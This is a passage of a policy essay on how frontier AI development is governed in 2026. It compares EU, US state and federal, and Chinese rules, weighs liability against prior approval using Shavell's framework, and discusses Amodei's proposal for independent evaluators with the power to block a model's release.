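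In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, although no binding pledge required it to. A company can evidently slow down voluntarily, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so. A government deciding whether to pass a law needs to know what will happen under different managers or in a worse financial year.

Some preventive measures are harder to reverse than others. A manager can switch off a classifier in minutes, but a developer that has filtered dangerous biology out of its training data can't quickly put it back. Easily reversed measures are more likely to last when removing them requires the consent of someone with no stake in the launch, and when outsiders would notice the removal. Embedded evaluators can help detect a removal, and a public authority acting under law is the obvious candidate to decide whether to consent to it.

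### What the law requires in December 2026

Neither American nor European law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. The laws mainly require developers to assess their own models, publish their plans and report serious incidents. Zhang and colleagues summarise the European, California and New York rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes Illinois's SB 315 and the other two state laws as transparency legislation.

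| Law | Status | Before release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test the most capable models and reduce systemic risks. Signatories of the Code adopt a safety and security framework | Under the Code, a report within two days of serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, or five days of a serious cybersecurity breach |
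| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | A report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | A report within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in early 2026 | Disclose safety procedures and tests | Report critical safety incidents |

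The European rules go furthest. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the legal duties behind it. Signatories sort models into tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it, which gives officials time to prepare. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

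The Act's duties mostly begin when a company places a model on the European market. A model that an American company uses only internally for research may fall outside them. SB 53 partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in their frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments.

SB 53 also gives a frontier safety policy some legal force, since a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law. But the company writes the framework itself, and can weaken a commitment by amending the document and publishing its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law. The publicity from a violation matters more than a fine of that size, but a company under enough commercial pressure might accept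 both.

The federal government has no comparable statute. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. In June, the president ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, but it is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, but it used export controls, which were not written for this purpose and don't set a safety test that a developer could pass.

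The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Companies agree to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check the controls, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent board committee in charge of getting problems fixed.

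This design is sensible because it puts somebody other than the engineers in charge of checking their work. But the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify a method of testing, so a company could honour it and still learn very little from its tests. The Accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as meeting its commitments under it. A company that left would face criticism but no penalty.

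The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would be the clearest American power to stop a model before it causes harm. But the word "imminent" may limit its use, because clear evidence of a catastrophe may come too late to prevent it.

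Much of the dispute over the bill is about state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original text would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and that the Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the president can veto what they pass.

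Until then, the state laws remain. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such a law generally takes an act of Congress.

Under measures from 2023, China requires providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues point out that China's rules mainly address content and security problems, not catastrophe. A model could pass by giving acceptable political answers and still be able to help with a weapon. The requirement shows that a large country with many AI developers can assess models before release, but it provides little evidence on whether doing so prevents catastrophes.

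The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had better-prepared institutions than technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for measures such as the ability to control deployment and the sharing of reports about incidents and near misses.

### Why liability isn't enough

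A government could let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. Officials then wouldn't have to know which safeguards work, and a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to find the cheapest way of avoiding it. The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

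Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, because companies know their own products better than officials do and courts have to act only when somebody gets hurt. But for a catastrophe, the other two considerations become much more important.

For example, a company might be able to pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, and a safeguard might cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%.

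| Damage from the disaster | Yearly value of the safeguard to everyone | Yearly value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $250 million |

The company has the right incentive for damages up to $50 billion. It can't lose more than that, so a larger disaster gives it no further reason to take precautions. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, a company that thought only of its own losses would refuse to pay for it, even though the safeguard's protection against the $1 trillion disaster would be worth five times as much. Letting courts award higher damages wouldn't help, since the company couldn't pay them.

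The company might also escape a lawsuit. The worst catastrophes might leave no court to hear the case. Even if courts survive, investigators may never learn which model, if any, helped an attacker start an epidemic. If the attacker used a stolen copy, a court would have to decide whether the developer should have protected it better.

Supporters of liability have proposed that governments require developers to carry insurance. This would increase the sum available and give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards, but insurers have limited funds too. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked an uninsurable catastrophe, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still has the money. This could work well if smaller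 accidents occur before a catastrophe, and the 2026 break-ins may have been such a warning, but it would not help if the catastrophe came first.

Liability therefore suits limited harms, such as a bank's losses after an AI agent breaks into its systems. Crowell & Moring's survey of the new Congress lists two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. For harms larger than any developer could pay for, Shavell's analysis supports rules that apply before harm occurs, but doesn't settle whether those rules should require publication, a particular safeguard or official approval of each model.

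### The case against prior approval

Amodei wants the United States to regulate AI much as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine models above a computing threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. His proposed waiting period between generations of models would be an additional requirement, and the bans on superintelligence go further.

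Amodei also sets out the main objection, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He associates this objection with the economist Friedrich Hayek. An official who doesn't understand a model may demand tests that are easy to run but have little to do with the danger. Amodei thinks a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have made this mistake, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. But if regulators wait until people understand a technology's effects, it may be too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

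Approval can also become slow. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he wants that to speed up. A frontier model would be obsolete in a fraction of that time. An AI agency would need deadlines and enough skilled staff to meet them, but the companies it regulates can pay those people much more.

Industry groups put more weight on the cost of conflicting rules. The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state laws on all kinds of AI, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of testing a few frontier models.

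The power to block models can also be abused. A president could delay a company's product because its owner had criticised him, and call it a safety decision. The secret order against Anthropic in June shows how little a government may explain. Amodei would limit the power to the four named dangers and add protection against political favouritism. At a minimum, an agency should have to give the developer its evidence, and an independent court should be able to review the decision quickly.

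In its draft law, Anthropic tries to meet some of these objections by covering very few companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the law would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, a system would rate evaluators and assign them. Officials would review the thresholds at least once a year.

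Assigning evaluators is probably the most valuable of these ideas, because their income then wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. It could also improve a weaker law that only required audits. But assigned evaluators would still have the problem of knowing whether a model that passed their tests would behave the same way outside them.

Prior approval also needs to come early enough. Inspectors can wait until an aircraft's maker wants to fly it, because it is harmless in the hangar, but a frontier model may be most dangerous while its developer is still testing it, as at OpenAI in July. A law that required approval only for public release would not have covered those tests. Legislators who accept the case for prior checks should apply them first to high-risk training and internal use, where existing laws are weakest.
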